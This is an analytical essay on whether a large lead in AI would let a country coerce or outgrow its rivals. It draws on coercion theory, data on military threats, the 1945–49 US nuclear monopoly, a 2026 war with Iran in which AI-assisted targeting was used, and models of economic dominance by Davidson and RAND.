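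In the formula, a concession that ends a country's independence might have a *c* of 200, so a 40% chance of harm worth 100 would be far too small a threat. The target may also expect *p* to fall as the stronger side tires of the war.

Mack wrote with Vietnam in mind. The United States dropped several times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had in the Second World War, and killed far more soldiers than it lost. American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

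American-led forces captured Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in 2003, but they then fought an insurgency for years, and the Iraqi governments that followed often ignored American wishes. In Afghanistan, the United States and its local allies drove the Taliban from Kabul in weeks in 2001, but the Taliban recaptured the city in August 2021 as American forces left. In both countries, brute force quickly removed the old government but did not give the United States lasting control of what replaced it. Weisiger argues that the United States did not fail for lack of military capacity, so an army with better AI could face the same problem after winning.

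Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) examines about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the material power of the other, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71% of them. But the weaker side's share of victories rose from 12% in wars that began between 1800 and 1849 to about half in those that began after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft explains weaker sides' victories mainly by strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, such as with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When one side attacked the enemy's forces directly and the other avoided battle, as guerrillas do, the weaker side won nearly two-thirds of the time. The rise in weaker sides' victories since 1950 may owe as much to nationalism, cheap automatic rifles and foreign aid for insurgents as to strategy. Overall,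 the stronger side has still won more than two-thirds of such wars.

### The record of military threats

Wars are cases where coercion has already failed, so a fair test must also include threats that worked. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened to use force if it refused. It excludes threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and cases in which a state had already seized what it wanted and told the other side to accept the loss. It counts a threat as a success only if the target complied with the main substance of every demand. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded.

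| Type of threat | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spends more than the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spends less than the target | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger has no nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilises troops or displays force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger makes no such display | 48 | 13% |

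Stronger challengers succeeded less often, by both measures of strength. Only six threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded, and the challenger plausibly hinted at using nuclear weapons in only one of them, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956. By comparison, two studies cited by Sechser found that threats to deter an attack on another country succeeded 50% to 59% of the time. This agrees with Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence, though the studies chose their cases differently.

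A threat counts as a failure here if the target didn't comply, even if the challenger later got what it wanted by force. Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so Sechser counts the American threat as a failure, even though the coalition then drove his army out. He records separately whether the challenger achieved its aims by force. The percentages don't adjust for how much the challenger demanded or how much the target cared.

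In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same 210 threats to study nuclear weapons, but counted a threat as successful only if the target gave way without major fighting. By this stricter standard, nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and non-nuclear states about 32%. They concluded that nuclear weapons are good for deterrence but poor for compellence, because a state can't use them to seize territory and would face severe political consequences if it used them for anything less than its own survival.

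Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. He found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals more than half the time, compared with about one time in six for the other side. He reasons that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to back down first.

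The two findings are largely compatible because they concern different situations. Most of the threats Sechser and Fuhrmann studied were against states without nuclear weapons, and all of them aimed to change the status quo. Kroenig's crises include cases in which the superior side was defending what it had. But he had only about 20 crises to study and counted each from both sides, so a few different outcomes, or a different judgement about who won, could change his result considerably. If he is right, an AI leader could gain influence over a nuclear rival through damage limitation alone.

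### Demands that strong states never have to make

These statistics leave out cases in which a strong state gets its way without making a threat. If a small country knows that its powerful neighbour would punish it for hosting a foreign military base, it may never offer to host one. The neighbour makes no demand or threat, so the case does not appear in the data. Researchers call this a selection effect because the cases they can see are not a fair sample of all disputes.

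In an invented example, a strong state and a weak state each have 100 disputes with other countries. In 80 of the strong state's disputes, the other side gives way without a threat. The strong state threatens the other 20 opponents, who already know how powerful it is and have chosen to resist anyway, and six comply. Only ten of the weak state's opponents give way without a threat. It threatens just ten others, in disputes where it is confident of success, and six comply. The strong state's threats work half as often as the weak state's, 30% of the time compared with 60%, but it gets its way in 86 disputes while the weak state does so in only 16.

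So the finding that stronger states make less successful threats doesn't show that strength reduces influence. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Sechser cites, showed that selection can even reverse the apparent effect of a state's interests on whether its deterrence works. Sechser excludes unspoken demands to make sure both sides understood the threat, so his data can't show how large such effects are.

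This defence of strength has limits. A state that fears its neighbour will usually avoid provoking it, but is less likely to give up something it already has before anyone asks. An AI leader that wanted other countries to close their laboratories would have to make many demands explicitly, and would then face the governments most determined to refuse. The data are a reasonable guide to what happens once demands are made explicitly.

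### What kind of harm makes a threat work

The formula leaves out the kind of harm, which Pape argues is important in *Coercion and Military Strategy*. He distinguishes punishment, which hurts civilians to make their government give in, from denial, which convinces a government that its military strategy can't succeed. He finds that in conventional wars denial can coerce an opponent, but punishment generally doesn't. His later book *Bombing to Win* (1996) reaches the same conclusion from more than 30 bombing campaigns between 1917 and 1991. Modern states can bear heavy civilian losses, and bombing seldom turns a population against its own government. Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because they can do unlimited damage to civilians.

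On this view, an AI leader would gain more by making a rival's army useless than by wrecking its power stations. Denial is also closer to brute force, since a government that knows it can't keep a territory can choose only whether to fight before losing it. Denial works less well when the leader needs something an army can't take, such as a promise not to do secret research.

### The American nuclear monopoly

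From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a close historical parallel to a large AI lead. Studying Soviet behaviour in this period is also a broader test than studying only explicit threats, because the bomb could have changed that behaviour without anyone mentioning it.

The US atomic monopoly was much weaker in practice than it sounds. Declassified US figures put the stockpile at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A team of specialists needed about two days to assemble one of the early bombs. Until 1948 only around 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, all in a single unit based in New Mexico. The bombers would have had to fly from bases in other countries to reach Soviet cities.

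American officers doubted that atomic weapons would win a war. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. It also warned that the bombing would unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. Pape later made a similar argument about punishment. The United States had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and the Soviet Union could in effect threaten to seize Western Europe if the United States attacked.

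The United States tried to use its nuclear lead to secure a lasting agreement through the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs before controls began, and the plan was never adopted.

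A central problem was that neither side could be sure the other would keep its part of the deal. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and end its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and then trust the Americans to disarm. It also expected the United States and its allies to have a majority in the new authority. American officials had a similar worry about the Soviet proposal, under which the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Rivals would have the same objection to an AI leader that offered to share the benefits after they had stopped competing.

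The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe. Communists falsified an election in Poland in January 1947, took control of Hungary later that year and seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Europe, and many people assumed they carried atomic bombs, though these aircraft couldn't carry them. The Soviet Union kept up the blockade for almost eleven months and ended it in May 1949, after the Western powers had shown they could supply the city by air.

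The American nuclear monopoly may have helped to deter a larger war, but it had little visible success in making the Soviet Union give up what it held. The Soviet Union did not shoot down the transport planes supplying West Berlin or invade Western Europe, though nobody knows whether it would have done so without the American bomb. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946 under American and United Nations pressure, but historians have found no record of the ultimatum Truman later said he had sent Stalin. Stalin said publicly that year that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, but the American lead had already given him a reason to order a crash programme to build his own.

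Some officers and public figures, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for using the atomic bomb against the Soviet Union, or threatening to, while only the United States had it. Pimpale says preventive war never got beyond a strategy exercise. The small stockpile and the Soviet army's position in Europe were good military reasons to reject it. A surprise attack would also have killed huge numbers of people in a country that had recently been an ally, and American voters and European governments were unlikely to support it. In April 1950, a few months after the monopoly ended, NSC-68, a policy paper written for Truman, said such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not make the Soviet government surrender.

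The United States also overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. Pimpale says both sides knew it would be short. But the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb in September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one. A country or company that leads in AI could also overestimate how long its lead will last, especially if a rival had stolen its model or kept its best system secret.

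### What a much larger AI lead would change

The simplest effect of a larger lead is to increase *p* and *h*. If the leader could do harm of 1,000 at almost no risk to itself, many targets that now refuse would comply, as long as they expected compliance to protect them. The American nuclear monopoly tells us little about a lead that large, because the United States had few bombs and a vulnerable position in Europe. A leader that could defend its allies and use AI to produce far better weapons in large numbers would have neither weakness.

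A large lead could also reduce the two sides' uncertainty about each other. In Sechser's model, a challenger that knows exactly how much the target can bear never provokes a war. AI might help the leading state learn that limit by analysing intercepted messages and past decisions. The leading state could then demand slightly less than the limit, or offer the right amount of compensation. But the target could try to hide its limit. Finland's negotiators recognised that Soviet questions about particular islands were meant to find theirs, and would not cooperate. A government may also not know its own limit until it has to choose.

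Unequal stakes would matter less if machines did the fighting. Mack's argument relies on the stronger side's public growing tired of casualties and expense. A leader that lost only cheap drones could fight for much longer, which would make its threats more believable. Some scholars argue that American threats fail because they require so little sacrifice from the United States that they are no evidence of its willingness to fight a long war. That objection would be weaker if a long war also required little sacrifice. But even a leader that could stay indefinitely would need some cooperation from the people it ruled.

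AI could make nationalist resistance stronger. Weisiger doubts that any AI could persuade people to act against their core interests. He expects that people who suspect an AI is behind messages favourable to the enemy will trust even true messages less and resist an occupier more. This is a prediction, not an observation from an actual occupation.

The problem of assurance would probably get much worse. A country that closed its AI laboratories might be unable to resist any later demand, whereas giving up a border province doesn't usually leave a country helpless. Past restraint would also be a less reliable guide to future behavior, because no state would ever have had so much to gain from breaking its word.

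Past a certain point, more power no longer helps. Because *p* − *g* can't be more than 1, no threat can work if conceding would hurt the target as much as the punishment would. A ruler who expects to lose his country and his life either way has nothing to gain from complying, however much harm the stronger state can do. That state would have to leave him something worth keeping and convince him that it wouldn't take it later.

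A leading state could reassure its rival that compliance is safe by moving in small steps, with each side giving something up before the next step, or by accepting inspections itself. It could also leave the rival with enough nuclear weapons to defend itself. Cebul and colleagues point out that promises of restraint seemed believable during the Cold War because each superpower could destroy the other. A leader that disarmed its rival completely could impose far more by force, but would lose the best evidence it could offer that compliance was safe.

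## The 2026 war with Iran as a test of AI-assisted force

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. It was the first war in which the American military used AI on a large scale to choose and plan its strikes. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and soon lost control of its own airspace. The war is therefore a test of how far a stronger state with AI can make another state obey when that state can't stop the attacks.

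### How Maven finds and ranks targets

American planners used the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works. The system combines data from many sources, 179 in 2024, on a single map. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. When an officer selects a target, the system lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems, moving each target between them by hand.

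Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. Officers can ask a language model questions in ordinary English and use it to look for patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credits language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

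Press reports disagree about how much Claude did in Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for each strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly but helps officers work with Maven's other parts, most of which are older than any language model. Both accounts could be right, because the newspapers were describing Maven as a whole.

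Defense One also describes the six steps in planning a strike. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven speeds up several of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs the war as head of US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026).

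### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, and experts cited by RTÉ say it was about twice the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struck just over 150 targets in the same period, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI, because the number of targets also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

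A series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence of what Maven contributes. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 war. But an exercise has no real enemy, and finding targets is only part of a campaign. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays a report in The Atlantic. Maven could produce target lists much faster than factories could replace the missiles, and by August Just Security was describing concern about dwindling stocks of munitions and interceptors.

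### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times published a Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. The Corps is Iran's most powerful military force. Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. That database continued to list the site as military, and the site entered Maven with the other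 candidate targets.

The officials blamed a combination of failures. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalize the targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection units reviewed the site. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that checks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies.

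An old database entry can cause a disaster without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on outdated maps. But a faster process gives such errors more chances to do harm. At a hypothetical rate of one uncaught error per 500 entries, a list of 150 targets will probably contain no mistakes, a list of 1,000 will contain two on average, and a list of 13,000 will contain 26. The rate of uncaught errors would rise if planners also spent less time on each target.

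AI's exact role in the Minab strike remains unconfirmed, and it is not publicly known whether Claude had anything to do with the target. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay publishing the inquiry's findings, and in late November 72news.ru reported that the Pentagon had still not named a cause. Defense One infers that planners chose targets faster than they could verify them, which fits the officials' account, but nobody has shown that a slower process would have caught the mistake. A letter from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) lists other strikes that killed civilians, including one near a wedding in September that killed five. The bomb in that strike was reportedly aimed at a communications site and missed, which would be a different kind of failure from choosing the wrong target.

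### What the bombing achieved

The campaign's aims changed. Official American statements named Iran's missiles, navy, nuclear programme and support for armed groups abroad, while political leaders also suggested they wanted to bring down the government. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, became an aim only after Iran closed it.

| Aim | Result by early December 2026 |
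|---|---|
| Control of the air | Achieved quickly over much of Iran |
| Removing the leadership | Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei killed on the first day; his son Mojtaba succeeded him |
| Bringing down the government | Not achieved |
| Destroying the navy and missile forces | Much of the traditional navy sunk; Iran can still launch missiles and drones |
| Securing the nuclear material | Location and condition of much of the enriched uranium unverified |
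| Reopening the Strait of Hormuz | Not achieved; traffic far below its pre-war level |

Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concludes that after nearly five months Washington had not achieved its central objectives. Iran's government had put down nationwide protests shortly before the war, and many Americans and Israelis expected the attack to topple it. Chatham House argues that foreign bombing let the government present itself as the defender of the nation and made its opponents reluctant to act. The government still insisted on enriching uranium and keeping its missiles, and it now also refused to give up control of the strait.

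The United States has acknowledged 23 military deaths and more than 850 wounded in the war, 72news.ru reports, and the Pentagon put the cost of operations and munitions at $48 billion.

### Two air wars

Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research institute, explain the mixed results in *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026). They think the United States fought two air wars at once. In their view, it won a war of destruction above 20,000 feet, where stealth aircraft and precision weapons decide the outcome, but lost a war of disruption near the surface, where Iran used cheap drones and missiles to make the strait too dangerous for shipping.

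Iran's main weapon in this second war was the Shahed, a slow, low-flying drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. American forces could shoot Shaheds down easily, but Iran had a great many of them. The threat of attack pushed American carriers, tankers and stealth fighters back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. From there, they could still bomb any part of Iran but could not police a strait 21 miles wide, where a drone can reach an oil tanker within minutes.

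Destroying most of Iran's weapons would not necessarily reopen the strait. Suppose Iran could hit one passing ship in five, and American strikes then destroyed 90% of its drones and missiles, reducing the risk to one in fifty. A tanker carrying two million barrels of oil at $100 a barrel has a cargo worth $200 million. If a hit destroyed the cargo, the expected loss would still be $4 million a trip, before counting the ship and its crew. In reality, insurance against war damage effectively collapsed, and hundreds of ships were stuck in the Gulf.

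The stakes were unequal, as in the wars Mack described. Bremer and Grieco argue that Iran could bear devastation, while the United States wanted to avoid even high petrol prices. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports. Iran could endure the blockade for at least 90 to 120 days, according to intelligence assessments, while consumers and allied governments were already complaining.

Bremer and Grieco's account describes the outcome well, but part of the problem they describe is having the wrong equipment, which a country can change. They want aircraft that can patrol at low altitude for long periods, mobile air defences and large numbers of cheap interceptors. AI could help to design and fly such weapons, but the United States would still have to manufacture them in quantity. Bremer and Grieco cite a $30 million contract that bought hundreds of drones when Iran was producing tens of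 thousands.

### Destruction without compliance

Just Security argues that better equipment would not have solved the whole problem. By early August, it writes, five months of uncontested air supremacy had produced "extensive destruction but not compliance". It identifies several problems that explain this, and AI-assisted targeting may make some of them worse.

The threat of bombing puts pressure on a government through the damage still to come, and the United States hit the most valuable targets first. Suppose everything it could bomb is worth 100 to Iran's leaders. If the first wave destroys 60 of that, they have at most 40 left to lose from further bombing. A system that finds and strikes targets faster uses up this threat sooner. A rapid attack can still make sense if the aim is to paralyse an army before ground forces advance, as in Iraq in 2003, but no ground force was ready to enter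 Iran.

Killing Khamenei on the first day also showed the other leaders that their survival was at stake, so they had little reason to think that conceding would protect them. The Revolutionary Guard's institutions survived and may have become stronger. Just Security cites the American military doctrine that killing a leader works best when nobody can easily replace him.

The United States also tried denial, which Robert Pape found works better than punishment, by attacking the ships, launchers and drone sites that Iran used against shipping. The attacks did not defeat Iran's strategy, because it required only a believable threat to ships, which a small remaining force could provide. Just Security observes that Iran had become a coercing party itself, by using the closed strait to put pressure on Washington.

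An aircraft also can't inspect a bombed tunnel. President Trump said American strikes in June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, but his administration attacked again within a year. International inspectors need access on the ground and declarations from Iran to account for the uranium, so accounting for it depends on Iran's cooperation however good the targeting is.

### Half a year of failed agreements

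The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April. In June they signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). By Iran's account, it could keep the uranium and dilute it at home, although the United States had first demanded its removal (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. and Iran Agree to 60-Day Ceasefire Deal to End Hormuz Crisis*, 2026). The bombing and blockade may have helped persuade Iran to offer dilution. But Iran also got sanctions relief that it hadn't had before the war, so each side influenced the other without controlling it.

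The deal collapsed within weeks in a dispute over the strait. By late August, the Trump administration had turned from air strikes to economic pressure. The Washington Examiner's *Iran and Oman come to agreement to open Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran negotiated a temporary shipping corridor with Oman but would not open it until the United States lifted its blockade and took other steps that Iran could verify.

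In November the talks stalled over the uranium. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if someone violated it two months later and the war resumed. He pointed out that fighting had restarted only 15 days after the June deal. The United States had also attacked in February while the two governments were negotiating. Araghchi has an interest in blaming Washington, but Cebul and colleagues would predict his complaint from a weak state that doubts a strong state's promises.

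The two sides still had no settlement in early December. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes American warships escorting tankers while Iran reported that ships were hitting mines. Trump had claimed "total control" of the strait in November. An Iranian naval commander said traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Araghchi admitted that sanctions were hurting Iran but said it had to bear them to be independent, and The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM acknowledges costly impact of US sanctions* found no sign that Iran was about to back down. The pressure could still produce concessions later.

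### How much the war says about AI

The war is weak evidence about what a very large AI lead would do. AI helped the United States choose targets for weapons it already had, and did not supply a new class of weapon. Iran was also far weaker than the United States before anyone added Claude to Maven. By Dahl's measure, AI's contribution is the difference between this war and the same war fought without AI, and nobody can observe that second war. The United States gained control of the air over Iraq in 1991 and 2003 without anything like Maven, so it could probably have done the same over Iran without Maven.

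Bad strategy also explains part of the failure. The aims kept shifting, and no ground force followed the first strikes. According to Just Security, American military leaders warned that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders rejected the warning. A government with a clear and limited aim might have achieved more with the same weapons.

These mistakes may be partly connected to the technology. Just Security warns that because air power is fast and easy to adjust, leaders are tempted to use it where it doesn't suit their aims. AI could add to that temptation by making large attacks quicker to prepare. Defense One, citing the journalist Shashank Joshi, makes the related point that carrying out operations well does not connect the targets to the purpose of the war.

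The war is evidence that a state without nuclear weapons can make victory more harmful to a stronger opponent than it is worth. Iran did this with drones, mines and its position on the Strait of Hormuz. Few countries border such a valuable chokepoint, but an AI leader would still have to find and defend every comparable weakness of its own and its allies.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, the United States achieved much more with a much smaller operation. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Defense One mentions reports that Pentagon leaders used Claude and other Anthropic tools to plan the raid, but what the tools contributed is not public. The immediate aim of removing one man from the country required only brute force.

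The United States then turned to coercion. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of the government still in place, and Trump warned that she would fare worse than Maduro if she didn't cooperate. In the following weeks her government released some political prisoners, accepted American control over sales of Venezuelan oil, and changed the law to give private companies a larger role in the oil industry, but it did not hand power to the opposition.

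The threat was believable because American forces had just shown that they could reach the president. But Rodríguez also had much less to lose by complying than Iran's leaders did, since she could meet these demands and stay in office. Some of the concessions may have required neither the raid nor the threat, because Maduro's own officials had reportedly offered American companies a large share of the country's oil in 2025.

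## Whether one country could dominate through economic growth

A country that produced nearly everything in the world could pay for most of what it wanted and would need little from anyone else. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could reach that position by growing faster than other countries, without attacking them or breaking any international norm. He calls the analysis speculative, and he does not consider whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

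### The argument from accelerating growth

Economic output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. AI and robots that could do all human work might change this, because a country could use its output to build more of them. Their labour would then add to output, and the growth rate itself could keep rising. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much, as Davidson acknowledges.

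He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic formula. If *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant, its output at time *t* is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two blocs that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the smaller bloc has multiplied its output by 2.97, the larger one has multiplied its own by 200 and produces 99% of the total.

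Less extreme growth could also put the leader far ahead. If the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth then accelerates until output doubles every two years, and the follower stays 14 years behind on the same path, the leader's economy ends up seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. A fixed time lead in AI becomes more valuable as progress speeds up for the same reason.

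### Trade, taxes and blockade

Because countries trade, the relevant measure is the size of a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to dominate through growth.

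Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of the American economy to the rest of the world rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73% of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and Britain started so small that more than nine-tenths of world output was still elsewhere at the end. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its main allies already have just over half of world output, about 50.5%, but only if the whole European Union is counted.

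No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by a factor of three, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept this, or withdraw from trade gradually, because very fast growth would soon make up the loss. But the leader might be hurt more than the others. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only a third of theirs, its share would fall to about 43%, and the others would together produce more than it did.

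Production abroad would also make it harder for the United States to dominate through growth. AI would supply mental work, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore have strong reasons to run factories in Germany, for example, where the output would count as German and the German government could tax it. If several AI companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

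A leader with no serious competitor could bargain harder. European companies, for example, built mines and railways in the colonies and gave the inhabitants little of the gain. But colonial governments answered to Europe, whereas Germany could tax or seize a foreign-owned factory on its soil. ASML could also refuse a bad offer and wait a few months for the second-best AI company to catch up.

In principle, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if its AI was far enough ahead and it could quickly build robots that made more robots. But it would have to import minerals and machinery while it did so, and other countries could stop its growth early with a blockade, or attack. The country would be safest from a blockade once it had most of the world's industry, but other governments would have most reason to impose one before then.

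### Keeping technology at home

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that technology spreads. A follower can copy technology faster than a leader can invent it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to build, even though the company kept the model itself secret. Rivals can also buy robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

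The leading country's government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies to prevent copying, which would make the country poorer in the short run but raise its share of future output. Davidson thinks American firms would compete to make those sales and that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. But he thinks an American-led bloc might extend its existing export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power might use obedient AI systems to run the government and block the sales.

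Followers might also copy the leader's technology too slowly to catch up. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere might still need months to understand a new machine, which would be obsolete by then. This argument holds if the followers have no comparable AI. If they can buy the leader's systems, or are only a little behind, their AI can speed up copying too, and they start with a finished product to study. Much therefore depends on whether rapid growth in the physical economy happens within the few months when one country has far better AI than everyone else, or over many years afterwards.

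Members of a winning bloc might also fear becoming the next victims. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology or binding commitments could reduce this fear within an alliance, and that a single country has a government to stop it from splitting.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world and eventually produce more than 99% of output, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort, and he is "pretty unsure" whether the United States or a bloc it led would even pass 90%.

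### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. But expanding into space might not increase the leading country's share, because a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries recognized their value. It could claim more if the first to arrive had a large advantage.

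A country could make a temporary lead permanent even if it claimed resources in space only in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose better technology gives it 90% of world output. That share would normally fall as technology approached its limits and other countries caught up. But if the country had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it would stay ahead even after the others matched its technology.

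Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but plausible. A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that helped its rivals. But it would need physical capital, of which the world has about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up would have to double its capital about every month to pass that total. Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double just after the arrival of AI with human-level abilities, so the company would reach only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should be counted from when AI had finished rapidly improving itself, because better designs might then allow faster doubling.

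### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models competition between a leader and a follower to find out when an early lead grows and when it fades. The title refers to a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

The model tracks the gap in technology, *x*, and the gap in deployment, *z*, meaning how much AI labour each side has put to work. Both are logarithms of the ratio between the leader and the follower, so zero means equality. Once the head start is over, and if there are enough chips and data centres, the gaps change at the rates

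d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + *bz*

The numbers *a* and *b* describe what each gap does by itself. They are negative if copying and imitation close it. A positive *a* means that better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster than the follower can, as in an intelligence explosion. The number β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. The gaps close only if

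*a* + *b* < 0 and *ab* > βρ

So a lead can grow even when imitation is closing both gaps. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9, then βρ is 0.81, which is much larger than *ab*, at 0.04. In this example, use improves the technology and better technology increases use much faster than the follower can copy either.

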